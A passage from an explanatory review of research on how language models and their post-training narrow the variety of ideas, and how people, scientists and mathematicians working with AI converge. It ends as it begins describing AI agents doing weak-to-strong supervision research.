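This is called sharpening. The ranking of the ideas stays the same and none disappears, but their variety falls from the equivalent of 4.0 equally used ideas to 2.9. Two researchers who each ask once receive the same idea 42% of the time, up from 29%. If ten researchers ask, the chance that at least one of them receives idea E drops from 40% to 8%.

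A model's ideas also depend on what the user types. Two researchers who type the same question get answers drawn from the same distribution, even if one has just spent a month on a failed experiment that would have led to a different idea, because the prompt doesn't mention the experiment. Giving the model more to read doesn't necessarily make up for this. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan replaced the abstracts with summaries of the full papers, the two models they tested moved slightly further from the human pattern. But everyone can read those papers, whereas a researcher's own notes would give the model information that other users don't have.

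### Comparing models before and after post-training

Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers per prompt from these versions on 15 tasks, then measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings:

| Change, as a share of the base model's diversity | Reasoning version | Ordinary assistant |
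|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from preferred answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity left | 38% | 34% |

The 16 answers to a prompt were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct ones before post-training and 1.8 afterwards. Their vocabulary was at least as varied after post-training, so readers can easily miss the drop in distinct answers.

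Typicality bias can't explain most of this loss. The reasoning version lost the most diversity while learning to imitate answers from just two other models, before it had learned from any preferences. A version trained only with reinforcement learning, without imitation or preference training, kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both the training method and the composition of the training data matter.

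Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Counting only correct answers left 38% of the drop in variety on a programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Stories from the two post-trained versions had much less variety but beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. It is harder to tell how much of the lost variety in research ideas was worth keeping, since nobody can mark an untested idea right or wrong.

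Post-training is only part of the reason that models are less varied than people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, compared ten open models with people on tasks such as linking words to colors. Models trained on human or AI preferences were generally no more varied than their counterparts without that training, except for the Gemma models in some tests. On the color task, no model of either kind was as varied as people.

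### How much variety can be restored?

The simplest adjustment is temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. In the five-idea example, a temperature of 2 would reverse the squaring by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. But real models apply temperature to each word instead of to whole ideas, so a setting high enough to bring back rare ideas also produces more nonsense. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) finds that such settings often fail to recover meaningful diversity.

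Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés, or to work out what most models would write and then do something else. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. Overall variety rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

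In verbalized sampling, a researcher asks a model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability, and then picks one at random according to those estimates. In the example, if the model listed all five ideas with their original probabilities, picking this way would restore the full 2.01 bits of entropy. If every researcher took the most probable answer instead, they would all get idea A and the entropy would be zero.

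Some indirect evidence suggests that lists contain more variety. In the data on time metaphors, 132 of the 750 answers gave several metaphors, although the prompt didn't ask for more than one. With these included, the answers were as varied as a set of 6.2 equally common metaphors, compared with 1.9 for answers that gave only one. But the lists often contained the same alternatives. The 2024 agent that produced only 5% distinct ideas had also been told not to repeat itself, so asking for variety may do little once a model has run out of distinct ideas. It is unknown how much of the gap in research ideas verbalized sampling would close.

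Developers can make larger changes during training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues first trained models on documents paired with descriptions of their content, then preserved the range of those descriptions during post-training. To answer a question, the model picks a description at random and writes an answer to fit it. The loss of diversity was up to six times smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys other methods, which keep good but rare answers in the training data or reward novelty. *CreativityNeuro* instead adjusted the weights of finished models, which cut the share of each model's ten most frequent words from 25.5% to about 15%. None of these figures is about research ideas. Even reversing the loss completely would only restore the base model's variety, which may still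 be less than people's.

Researchers can mix models from different developers themselves. Terwiesch and colleagues found that doing so made product ideas more varied, and they list it among several techniques that can bring variety almost to the human level. For research ideas, the data from Chen, Zhao and Cohan suggest a limit to how much mixing can help. A mixture's share of bridge ideas is an average of its members' shares, so no mixture of the nine models could have a share below 47.1%. Someone who had been using the model with a 64.2% share could close at most a third of the gap to the human figure of 12.1%, and someone using the model with a 47.1% share would close none of it. A mixture could still contain more varied topics or techniques within each kind of idea.

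Terwiesch and colleagues had particular success when people identified unmet needs and the AI proposed products to meet them. Similarly, each researcher on an alignment team could write down a failure that puzzles them before anyone consults a model. The model would then start from several different problems instead of one shared question.

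## What happens to the variety of people's ideas when they work with AI?

A language model's narrow range of ideas matters less if people ignore most of its suggestions or develop them in different directions. Experiments on stories, toys, essays and metaphors have tested what people do. In most of them, people who used AI produced better individual work, but their work was also more alike.

### How experiments detect homogenization

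In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI. Judges then rate each product without knowing who used AI, and the researchers measure how similar the products in each group are, usually with embeddings.

Studies need random assignment because people who choose to use AI may already differ from people who don't. They also need to compare the products with each other to detect homogenization, because judges who rate one product at a time would give high marks to fifty copies of the same excellent idea.

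In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people using ChatGPT had produced ideas that were more original and useful than those of people working alone. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with one another, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from the people without ChatGPT was unique. The toy task is an extreme case, but ChatGPT significantly reduced variety in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments.

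### Better stories that were more alike

In an early experiment on this question, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third had no AI, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book.

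| Change compared with no AI | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (out of 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The increases in similarity are small in absolute terms, but they equal 11% and 9% of the range of scores among stories written without AI, which was only 8.1 points. Offering five ideas instead of one raised the ratings further, but most of the convergence remained.

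Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group produces a narrower set of stories. Ratings improved most for writers who had scored low on a creativity test and hardly changed for those with the highest scores.

### How large is the effect on average?

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. The conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that output was more similar with AI, by an average of a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted product is more typical of its group than about 63% of products made without AI. The effect is small but statistically significant,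 and publication bias doesn't explain it.

AI homogenized people's ideas most when they had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of proposing improvements to public transport, compared with more open tasks such as thinking of creative uses for a paperclip. A defined problem may have fewer obvious good answers, so people may rely more on the AI's predictable ones. Many alignment problems, such as reducing sycophancy, are defined problems.

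The analysis also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks made before and after AI tools became common. This finding is less certain because it comes from few studies, and other things may have changed over the same period.

### Why people converge

People can converge because the AI gives many of them the same suggestion, because they anchor on the first idea they see, or because they accept a suggestion that is good enough instead of looking for a better one. These causes reinforce one another. Suppose two people each keep the AI's suggestion with probability a, and their suggestions match with probability m. If these events are independent, the chance that both end up with the same AI idea is

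a²m.

If each person keeps an AI suggestion with probability a = 0.8, and two people's suggestions match with probability m = 0.4, the chance that both people keep matching suggestions is 26%. Making the suggestions half as likely to match reduces this to 13%. Making people half as likely to keep a suggestion reduces it to 6%, because both people have to keep theirs for their work to match. The way people use AI can therefore matter more than how varied its suggestions are.

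The clearest evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike by giving them similar suggestions comes from an experiment with 36 people. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski had each person do half of their tasks with ChatGPT and half with a creativity tool that didn't use AI. Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT, but each person's own ideas were about as varied as with the other tool. If ChatGPT had narrowed everyone's thinking, each person's own ideas should have become less varied too.

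Anchoring is harder to isolate. Doshi and Hauser compared writers' stories with AI ideas on the same topic. Stories by writers who had received an AI idea were about 5% more similar to that idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen one. The writers kept part of what they saw, but perhaps because it was good rather than because they saw it first. Experiments that vary when writers see the AI's suggestions are more informative. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Qin and colleagues in which writers who consulted a model before thinking for themselves converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not. Both groups received suggestions, so shared suggestions alone can't explain the difference.

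Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests that people accept ideas without comparing them. They gave 148 teams of three a product-design task with 15 minutes to collect ideas, 15 minutes to select and develop the best, and a short review. Some teams had AI throughout, some only while collecting ideas, and some only while selecting them. Teams that had AI only while selecting used 29% of their requests in that stage to get new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had AI throughout. Their AI-written text was also more likely to enter the final proposal almost unchanged, without appearing in the team's chat.

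These teams already had their own ideas, so anchoring on a first suggestion is an unlikely explanation. Huang and colleagues argue that late in a task, people would rather develop proposals than compare another option, so they keep it. Their main results are about quality and where ideas came from, not how similar different teams' proposals were. None of these experiments varied all three causes, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

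### Does the effect last after people stop using AI?

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students who did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT users did better while they had it. When everyone worked without it on the seventh day and again 30 days after the experiment, the former users' creative performance had returned to its earlier level, but their work was still more alike. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also reports that homogenization persisted when people later worked without AI.

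De Rooij and Biskjaer consider the evidence for a lasting effect preliminary because few studies have looked for one. If the effect is real, copying can't fully explain it, since people's ideas remained more alike on new tasks. People may have learned the kind of answer the model usually gives. If so, a researcher who stops using a chatbot for a week might not recover their earlier range of ideas.

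### Starting with one's own idea

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for unpleasant experiences, such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked without AI. Others received five AI-written metaphors before composing their own, and a third group wrote a metaphor first and then received AI suggestions for explaining it. The table shows how similar the average metaphor was to the others in its group, so higher scores mean less variety:

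| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became significantly more alike when AI suggested them, but not in the third group, where AI helped only with explanations. This is partly a result of the design, because the AI in that group never suggested a different metaphor. A researcher who discusses a new idea with a chatbot is less protected from this effect, since the chatbot can suggest replacing the idea. The third group's explanations did become more uniform. When Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, the group's work was more alike than that of people without AI.

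Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers'. When AI wrote the metaphors, the difference was no longer detectable, though the data aren't enough to establish that it shrank. Individuals also had an incentive to work in the less varied way, because AI-written metaphors raised ratings for aptness and explanation quality in both language groups, while AI help with explanations alone raised ratings only for native speakers.

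Asking AI to edit a finished draft can change its argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had written the essays in 2021 and revised them without AI. Their revisions were smaller and changed the essays in different ways. The models moved the essays in a common direction, and changed their meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar. In a separate experiment with 100 people, heavy AI use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the AI, so undecided people may have relied on it more.

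The instructions people give an AI can also affect how varied the ideas in its writing are. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays using three different prompts. The rewritten essays had 70% to 78% less variation in how they connected their parts, but more variation in the number of perspectives they considered. More specific instructions could also make the depth of their arguments more varied. A language model scored all the essays, and no students used the AI themselves, so it is unclear whether people would get the same benefit.

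The product-design experiment, together with the findings on writers, suggests that people should think alone, then consult AI, and only then choose among their ideas. In the experiment, teams with early access to AI had about 20 distinct ideas when they began selecting, compared with about four for teams that had not yet used AI. Experts rated the early-access teams' proposals 0.62 standard deviations higher than those of teams with late access. When language models judged the same proposals, their ratings showed the benefit of having AI but not the harm of getting it late. A laboratory that relies on AI to evaluate proposals could therefore miss this harm.

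### Several assistants instead of one

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) compared essays written with no AI, one assistant, or two assistants with different roles. For an argumentative essay, one of the two assistants raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. Among the 247 people who produced usable essays, the average similarity of the essays' main points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Both kinds of assistance improved the essays.

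In the single-assistant group, some people had Claude and others had ChatGPT, so giving different models to different people was not enough to prevent convergence. The difference between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), and the experiment can't separate the effect of two models from the effect of two roles. People with two assistants were also more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

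Varied instructions can produce more varied ideas even from a single model. Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied product ideas by randomly assigning the AI personas or design constraints. The AI also covered more of the range of possible ideas as they increased the number it generated from 100 to 1,000. A laboratory would benefit from such a large pool only if its researchers each chose different ideas.

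AI can even increase the variety of a group's ideas. Huang and colleagues mention an experiment in which seeing AI-written examples, without working with the AI, raised collective diversity. An unfamiliar example may give people something to react to while they still come up with their own ideas.

### Suggestions fitted to each researcher

An assistant could instead give each researcher ideas that suit their background. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, using profiles of 95 AI researchers based on their publications and biographies. Their system, DivAlign, has a language model propose five research directions for each person. The model then scores how well each direction fits, based on whether the researcher could carry it out, understand the relevant literature and learn something new.

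DivAlign selects one direction per researcher, one at a time, by looking for the highest value of

fit − 0.2 × similarity,

where similarity is measured against the closest direction it has already selected for someone else. Suppose one direction has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.90 to a colleague's direction. Its score is 0.62. A direction with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.68, so the researcher gets that one.

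| Method | Similarity to the closest other direction | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief profile, one proposal | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile, one proposal | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed profile, best fit among five | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed profile, five proposals, penalty for similarity | 0.608 | 0.773 |

A detailed profile of each researcher made the suggestions fit better but no less repetitive, probably because people in the same subfield have similar profiles. Generating five suggestions reduced repetition, and comparing them across researchers reduced it slightly more, with almost no loss of fit. When each person received their best fit, a more capable model's suggestions fit better but were more repetitive.

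The penalty for similarity provides some of the coordination that Kitcher's researchers lack when they all choose the most promising method. But it requires a record of what the system has recommended to everyone, which private conversations with a chatbot don't provide. Sixteen AI researchers compared sets of suggestions without knowing their source, and more often preferred DivAlign's for breadth, distinctness and quality. The fit scores are weaker evidence, because the same model generated the directions and scored them. Nobody in the study carried out the directions, so the study measured the variety of the advice rather than the variety of the research that would follow.

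### Would alignment researchers converge too?

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, working on tasks that took minutes. An alignment researcher knows the literature and can recognise a suggestion that others have already tried. Expertise may therefore make people less likely to accept an AI's ideas, but it may not make them ask for fewer. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the most creative writers requested AI ideas as often as the others, even though they gained little from them.

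Longer projects could reduce or increase the effect. Two researchers who start with the same suggestion may get different experimental results and go in different directions. But they will probably consult AI again about those results, and each time they may both get the same advice. The longest of these experiments, with a week of tasks and a follow-up a month later, is much shorter than most research projects.

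The participants also had little reason to differ from one another. Doshi and Hauser didn't pay more for better or more creative stories. Dong and Yakura asked for novel, surprising metaphors and told people to avoid clichés, yet AI-written ideas still made the metaphors more alike. A general request for originality therefore isn't enough to prevent this. But researchers have a stronger motive to differ, because someone who publishes an idea second gets less credit.

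That motive works only if researchers know what their rivals are doing. Ten people who privately receive the same suggestion may each believe it is unusual and find out otherwise only when the papers appear. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect some convergence when alignment researchers ask the same model for ideas about the same well-defined problem, though we can't estimate how much from them. Competition would protect better against convergence if researchers shared their plans before spending months on the same idea.

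## Has science narrowed where researchers use AI?

The experiments on stories and essays lasted minutes or days, so they can't show what happens when scientists use AI for years. Publication records cover whole careers, although the scientists in them chose whether to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers, and the later papers that cited them cited one another 22% less often.

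### Finding the papers that used AI

To identify which of 41 million papers used AI, Hao and colleagues trained a language model called BERT to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts. They first trained it to distinguish papers in eight AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers. They then used it to find more venues that publish mostly AI work, and trained it again on papers from those venues.

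To check the results, 12 experts labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had an F1 score of 0.875 against their labels. The formula is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of flagged papers that really used AI, and R is the share of AI papers that the model flagged. If P and R were equal, the model would miss one AI paper in eight, and one flag in eight would be wrong. One false alarm was a geology paper that used the word "deep" to describe uncertainty.

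The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the common methods in these papers were older kinds of machine learning, such as networks that classify images, though language models have recently become common too. A scientist who asks a chatbot for ideas but doesn't mention it in the title or abstract counts as not using AI.

### How much does AI help a scientist's career?

The large differences in output and citations are probably due in large part to which scientists use AI. A scientist counts as an AI user after publishing one paper that uses AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. If every paper had the average 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with ten papers would have a 7% chance of counting as a user, and one with 100 papers would have a 53% chance.

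Hao and colleagues also made a fairer comparison. They matched scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24% more citations a year and publishing 10% more papers. Ambition or a better-equipped laboratory could also explain part of this difference. Still, gains of that size would give each scientist a good reason to use AI, whatever its effect on the field.

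Teams on AI papers were 19% smaller, averaging 5.6 people compared with 6.9 for other papers. They had 31% fewer junior scientists, meaning those who had not yet led a project, and 11% fewer established scientists. Junior scientists accounted for about two thirds of the difference in team size. Some studies have linked small teams to more disruptive work, but these AI papers had lower disruption scores than other papers and covered a narrower range of topics. Replacing colleagues with AI therefore may not make a team's work more original, even though the team is smaller.

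### Measuring the range of topics

Hao and colleagues call their main measure of variety "knowledge extent". They calculated it separately for each field:

1. An embedding model built for scientific literature gave every paper 768 coordinates.
2. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random.
3. They averaged the coordinates of each group to find its center.
4. They measured the distance from the center to the paper farthest from it.
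5. They repeated this 1,000 times with new random draws and compared the typical results.

As a formula,

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the center of its group. The groups must be the same size because a larger one is more likely to contain a very unusual paper. The AI papers' median extent was 4.63% smaller. It was smaller in all six fields, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

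Each group's score is its extent, the distance from its center to its farthest paper, so a single paper determines it. Five papers on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a center of 2 and an extent of 2. Five papers at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 have a center of 3 and an extent of 4, although four of them are at the same position. But Hao and colleagues also measured each group's entropy, and AI papers scored lower on that too, so the result doesn't depend only on a few outliers.

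The 4.63% is a difference in distance, not the share of topics lost. It also compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than science before and after AI. If a field has 1,000 papers on 100 topics and AI users add 50 papers on three of those topics, the AI papers are narrower than the rest, but the field still covers all 100 topics. It loses variety only if the people who wrote the 50 papers would otherwise have worked on something else, which can't be determined from publication records.

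Because embeddings also reflect wording, papers on lung scans and on hospital waiting times may look alike if both abstracts describe a neural network. Papers that share another popular technique might seem to cover a narrow range of topics for the same reason. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology, but only on citations, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

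### Do the later papers build on one another?

For follow-on engagement, Hao and colleagues took all the papers that cite a given paper and counted how many of them also cite each other. If n papers cite the original and there are k citations among them, the score is

EG = 2k/(n(n − 1)).

Ten papers form 45 pairs, so if nine of those pairs contain a citation, the score is 20%. A score 22% lower would mean about seven pairs. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular paper but take little notice of one another. Citations were also spread less evenly among AI papers than among other papers. The Gini coefficient for citations, which is 0 if every paper receives the same number and close to 1 if one paper receives nearly all, was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the others.

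A more favorable explanation for the lower engagement is that researchers in unrelated areas may all cite an AI paper because its method is useful to them, but have no reason to cite each other. The papers that cited an AI paper ranged 3.46% farther from it than those that cited other work, which fits this explanation well.

Hao and colleagues point to duplication as another sign of lonely crowds. Among papers with a source in common, the closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 77% closer together than the closest pairs that did. Two teams may therefore have done almost the same work without knowing it. But there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so they were more likely to include an extremely close pair by chance.

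### Does AI work follow the data?

Hao and colleagues think papers that use AI are narrower because AI needs data. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict protein structures from a large collection of known structures. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have no such collection. If AI is most useful where data are plentiful, scientists have an incentive to move to questions with plenty of data, and questions with little data get less attention.

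To test this, they counted how often papers on each topic used words such as "data" and "dataset", then compared that with the share of those papers that used AI. The correlation was 0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 after 2022. A topic's earlier citations, its earlier disruption scores and its funding were almost unrelated to AI use.

The count of data words is a weak measure of how much data a topic has, because AI papers often mention data and may raise the count themselves. Differences between data-rich and data-poor topics also can't be the whole explanation, because when Hao and colleagues divided topics into ten tiers by how much data they seemed to have, AI papers were still narrower within every tier. Researchers may also copy earlier AI successes or pick problems that suit a familiar method, but the study didn't test either possibility.

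It is also unclear how much harm a narrower range does. Across 252 subfields, those with a wider range of topics had about the same citations and disruption scores as narrower ones. Hao and colleagues conclude that variety doesn't hold a subfield back, but the same data show no benefit from it. Citations may be a poor way to detect any benefit, since a neglected topic can go uncited for years before it turns out to matter.

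The data leave out computer science and mathematics, because researchers in those fields develop AI methods as well as use them. Nearly all alignment research is in computer science, so the study contains almost none of it. The explanation about data might still apply to alignment research, with benchmarks in place of datasets, since AI agents need a score to improve.

### More novelty in each paper

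*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, June 2026), another large study, is more encouraging. It compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't, all published between 2004 and 2024, and measured novelty in two ways. A paper counted as having an unusual combination of sources if it ranked in the top 10% of its field for citing journals that authors rarely cite together. It counted as introducing a new idea if its title or abstract contained a phrase that nobody had used before and that at least one later paper repeated.

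The table gives the difference from papers without AI, in percentage points, after controls for field, year, number of authors and other features:

| Use of AI | Example | Unusual sources | New phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Running an existing image classifier on photographs of cells | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adaptation | Redesigning the classifier for cells | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| Foundational | Inventing a new kind of classifier | +10.3 | +7.3 |
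| All AI papers | | +16.1 | +5.0 |

The figures for unusual sources may exaggerate the benefit. Ding and colleagues warn that much of the advantage for tools could be mechanical, because a biologist who uses computer vision has to cite both biology and computer vision. The figures for new phrases avoid that problem but depend on the controls. Without them, 20.6% of AI papers introduced a new phrase, compared with 22.4% of other papers.

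AI could make individual papers more novel and still lead to the narrower range that Hao and colleagues found. Ding and colleagues compare each paper with earlier literature, while Hao and colleagues compare papers with one another. Suppose ten biologists, who each study a different organism in a different way, all start running the same image classifier on photographs of their organism's cells. Each paper now counts as novel because it cites computer vision alongside work on that organism, a combination few people have used. But the ten papers are more alike than before because they are all about classifying cell images.

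How researchers use AI could affect how similar their work becomes. The ten biologists' work would probably differ more if each had to adapt the classifier to a problem unique to their organism. Ding and colleagues found more new phrases in papers of that kind, but they didn't test whether the papers also differed more from one another.

### What changed with language models?

In most of these papers, researchers used AI for one task, such as classifying images, and did the rest themselves. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) distinguishes this from work in which language-model agents also search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft the paper. Such agents can influence a project at many more points, so evidence about image classifiers is a poor guide to their effects. Hao and colleagues did find the same narrowing in papers published since 2023, but only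 among those whose titles or abstracts revealed that they used AI.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) looked for undisclosed AI use. They built a detector for AI-written text and applied it to more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Scientists who appeared to use language models posted about a third more papers on the main site for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on sites for biology and social science. These scientists also drew on a wider range of literature, including more books and newer, less cited work.

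This is some evidence against the worry that models trained on famous papers will keep directing researchers to those same papers. But it concerns each scientist's reading, and scientists could each read more widely while all discovering the same new books. The detector also recognises only AI-written prose, so it would classify someone who got a hypothesis from a chatbot but wrote the paper unaided as a non-user.

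Grant applications are closer to the choice of what to study. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by Qian and colleagues that AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. If AI is the cause, the effect could last for years, because a grant determines what a laboratory works on next.

Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* argues that language models are mostly making existing problems worse, by speeding up the "genre-fication" of research. Scientists already had reasons to write papers that resemble successful ones, and AI makes it easier to do so. That seems plausible for writing and grant proposals. There isn't yet enough evidence from the years since ChatGPT to say whether it is also true of the range of topics that scientists study.

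### Is science becoming a monoculture?

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned of something larger than a slightly narrower range of topics. They studied scientists' hopes for AI, which include reading the literature, standing in for human participants, analysing enormous datasets and judging other people's work. They argued that these uses could lead to two kinds of monoculture:

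- In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favor the questions and methods that suit AI over those that don't.
- In a monoculture of knowers, the standpoint built into AI tools replaces the different standpoints of people, often because the tools seem objective.

In an interview with Scientific American, Crockett compared this to farming. A single crop is efficient, but one pest can destroy all of it.

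Messeri and Crockett also argued that scientists might not notice the narrowing. If AI makes thousands of hypotheses easy to test, a researcher may believe they have explored every reasonable possibility when they have explored only the ones AI can test. Asking scientists whether their field has narrowed would then reveal little, so measurements like those of Hao and colleagues are valuable despite their faults.

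Those measurements support a mild version of the first monoculture. AI use is more common where data are abundant, and this association has grown stronger over time, as we would expect if the argument were right. But even if every paper in the six fields resembled today's AI papers, knowledge extent would fall by only about 5%. *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, a 2026 comment, describes the change as already under way. The publication data are more consistent with a small shift towards certain topics than with a monoculture, although that shift will matter more as the share of AI papers grows.

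The claim that AI creates a monoculture of knowers is still largely untested. AI papers have fewer junior scientists, which may mean that fewer points of view go into each project, but counting authors can't show how differently they think. A direct test would be to have researchers with and without AI interpret the same ambiguous results, then compare how much the researchers in each group disagree with one another.

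### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, AI can now produce the main result by itself. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that OpenAI announced a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself.

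The declaration accepts that AI can solve major problems in many areas of mathematics, but objects that solving them is a proxy for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test because people could usually solve it only by finding new ideas, which others then simplified until students could learn them. If companies race to produce answers, they may get them without this process, and the signatories fear that the "mass production" of true-or-false results will harm the conditions that produce new ideas.

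Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a reason this could affect what people study next. Someone who lacks the crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so having plenty of answers doesn't ensure that they will ask good questions. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls how much he learned from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He noticed that if you list the nth powers and keep taking differences, you eventually get n! every time. (The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which differ by 2 and 2.) If an AI had given him a proof, he would have had no reason to look for such patterns.

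In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the declaration. He agrees that understanding is the real value of mathematics, but says the meaning of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in much the same way. This may work well with enough people, but AI can produce proofs faster than a community can digest them.

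Neither side has measured whether mathematicians now study a narrower range of problems. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), describes one way this could happen. Even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising directions secret. That secrecy would make it harder for them to avoid duplicating one another's work.

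## What happened when AI agents did alignment research?

Nobody appears to have measured whether alignment researchers' ideas have become more or less varied since they began working with AI. Rios-Sialer argues that homogenization should be a central concern in AI safety, but tested a language model's stories, not researchers' ideas. The only evidence about researchers is personal accounts. Some people in the field have described planning sessions that began with a chatbot's list of ideas and hardly went beyond it, while others say they find AI useful for finding flaws in an argument. These accounts can't show how common either experience is. A survey could give a rough idea, and METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out that surveys are easy to run inside AI companies and can cover qualitative questions that are otherwise hard to study.

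The closest evidence comes from two 2026 experiments in which AI agents did alignment research. The experiments measured how varied the agents' ideas were, which will matter more as agents do more of the work. They did not measure how agents affect the people who use them. Both experiments came from Anthropic, which also makes the model the agents ran on.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April, Wen and colleagues gave a team of agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained on a weaker model's labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and if the strong model copies them, it repeats the mistakes. But the strong model may already be able to give more accurate answers than the labels, and a good training method would bring out that ability.

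In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. As a formula, the performance gap recovered is

PGR = (s − w)/(c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is its accuracy after training on the teacher's labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, and the teacher's labels bring it to 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

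Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23, while nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents used a total of 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

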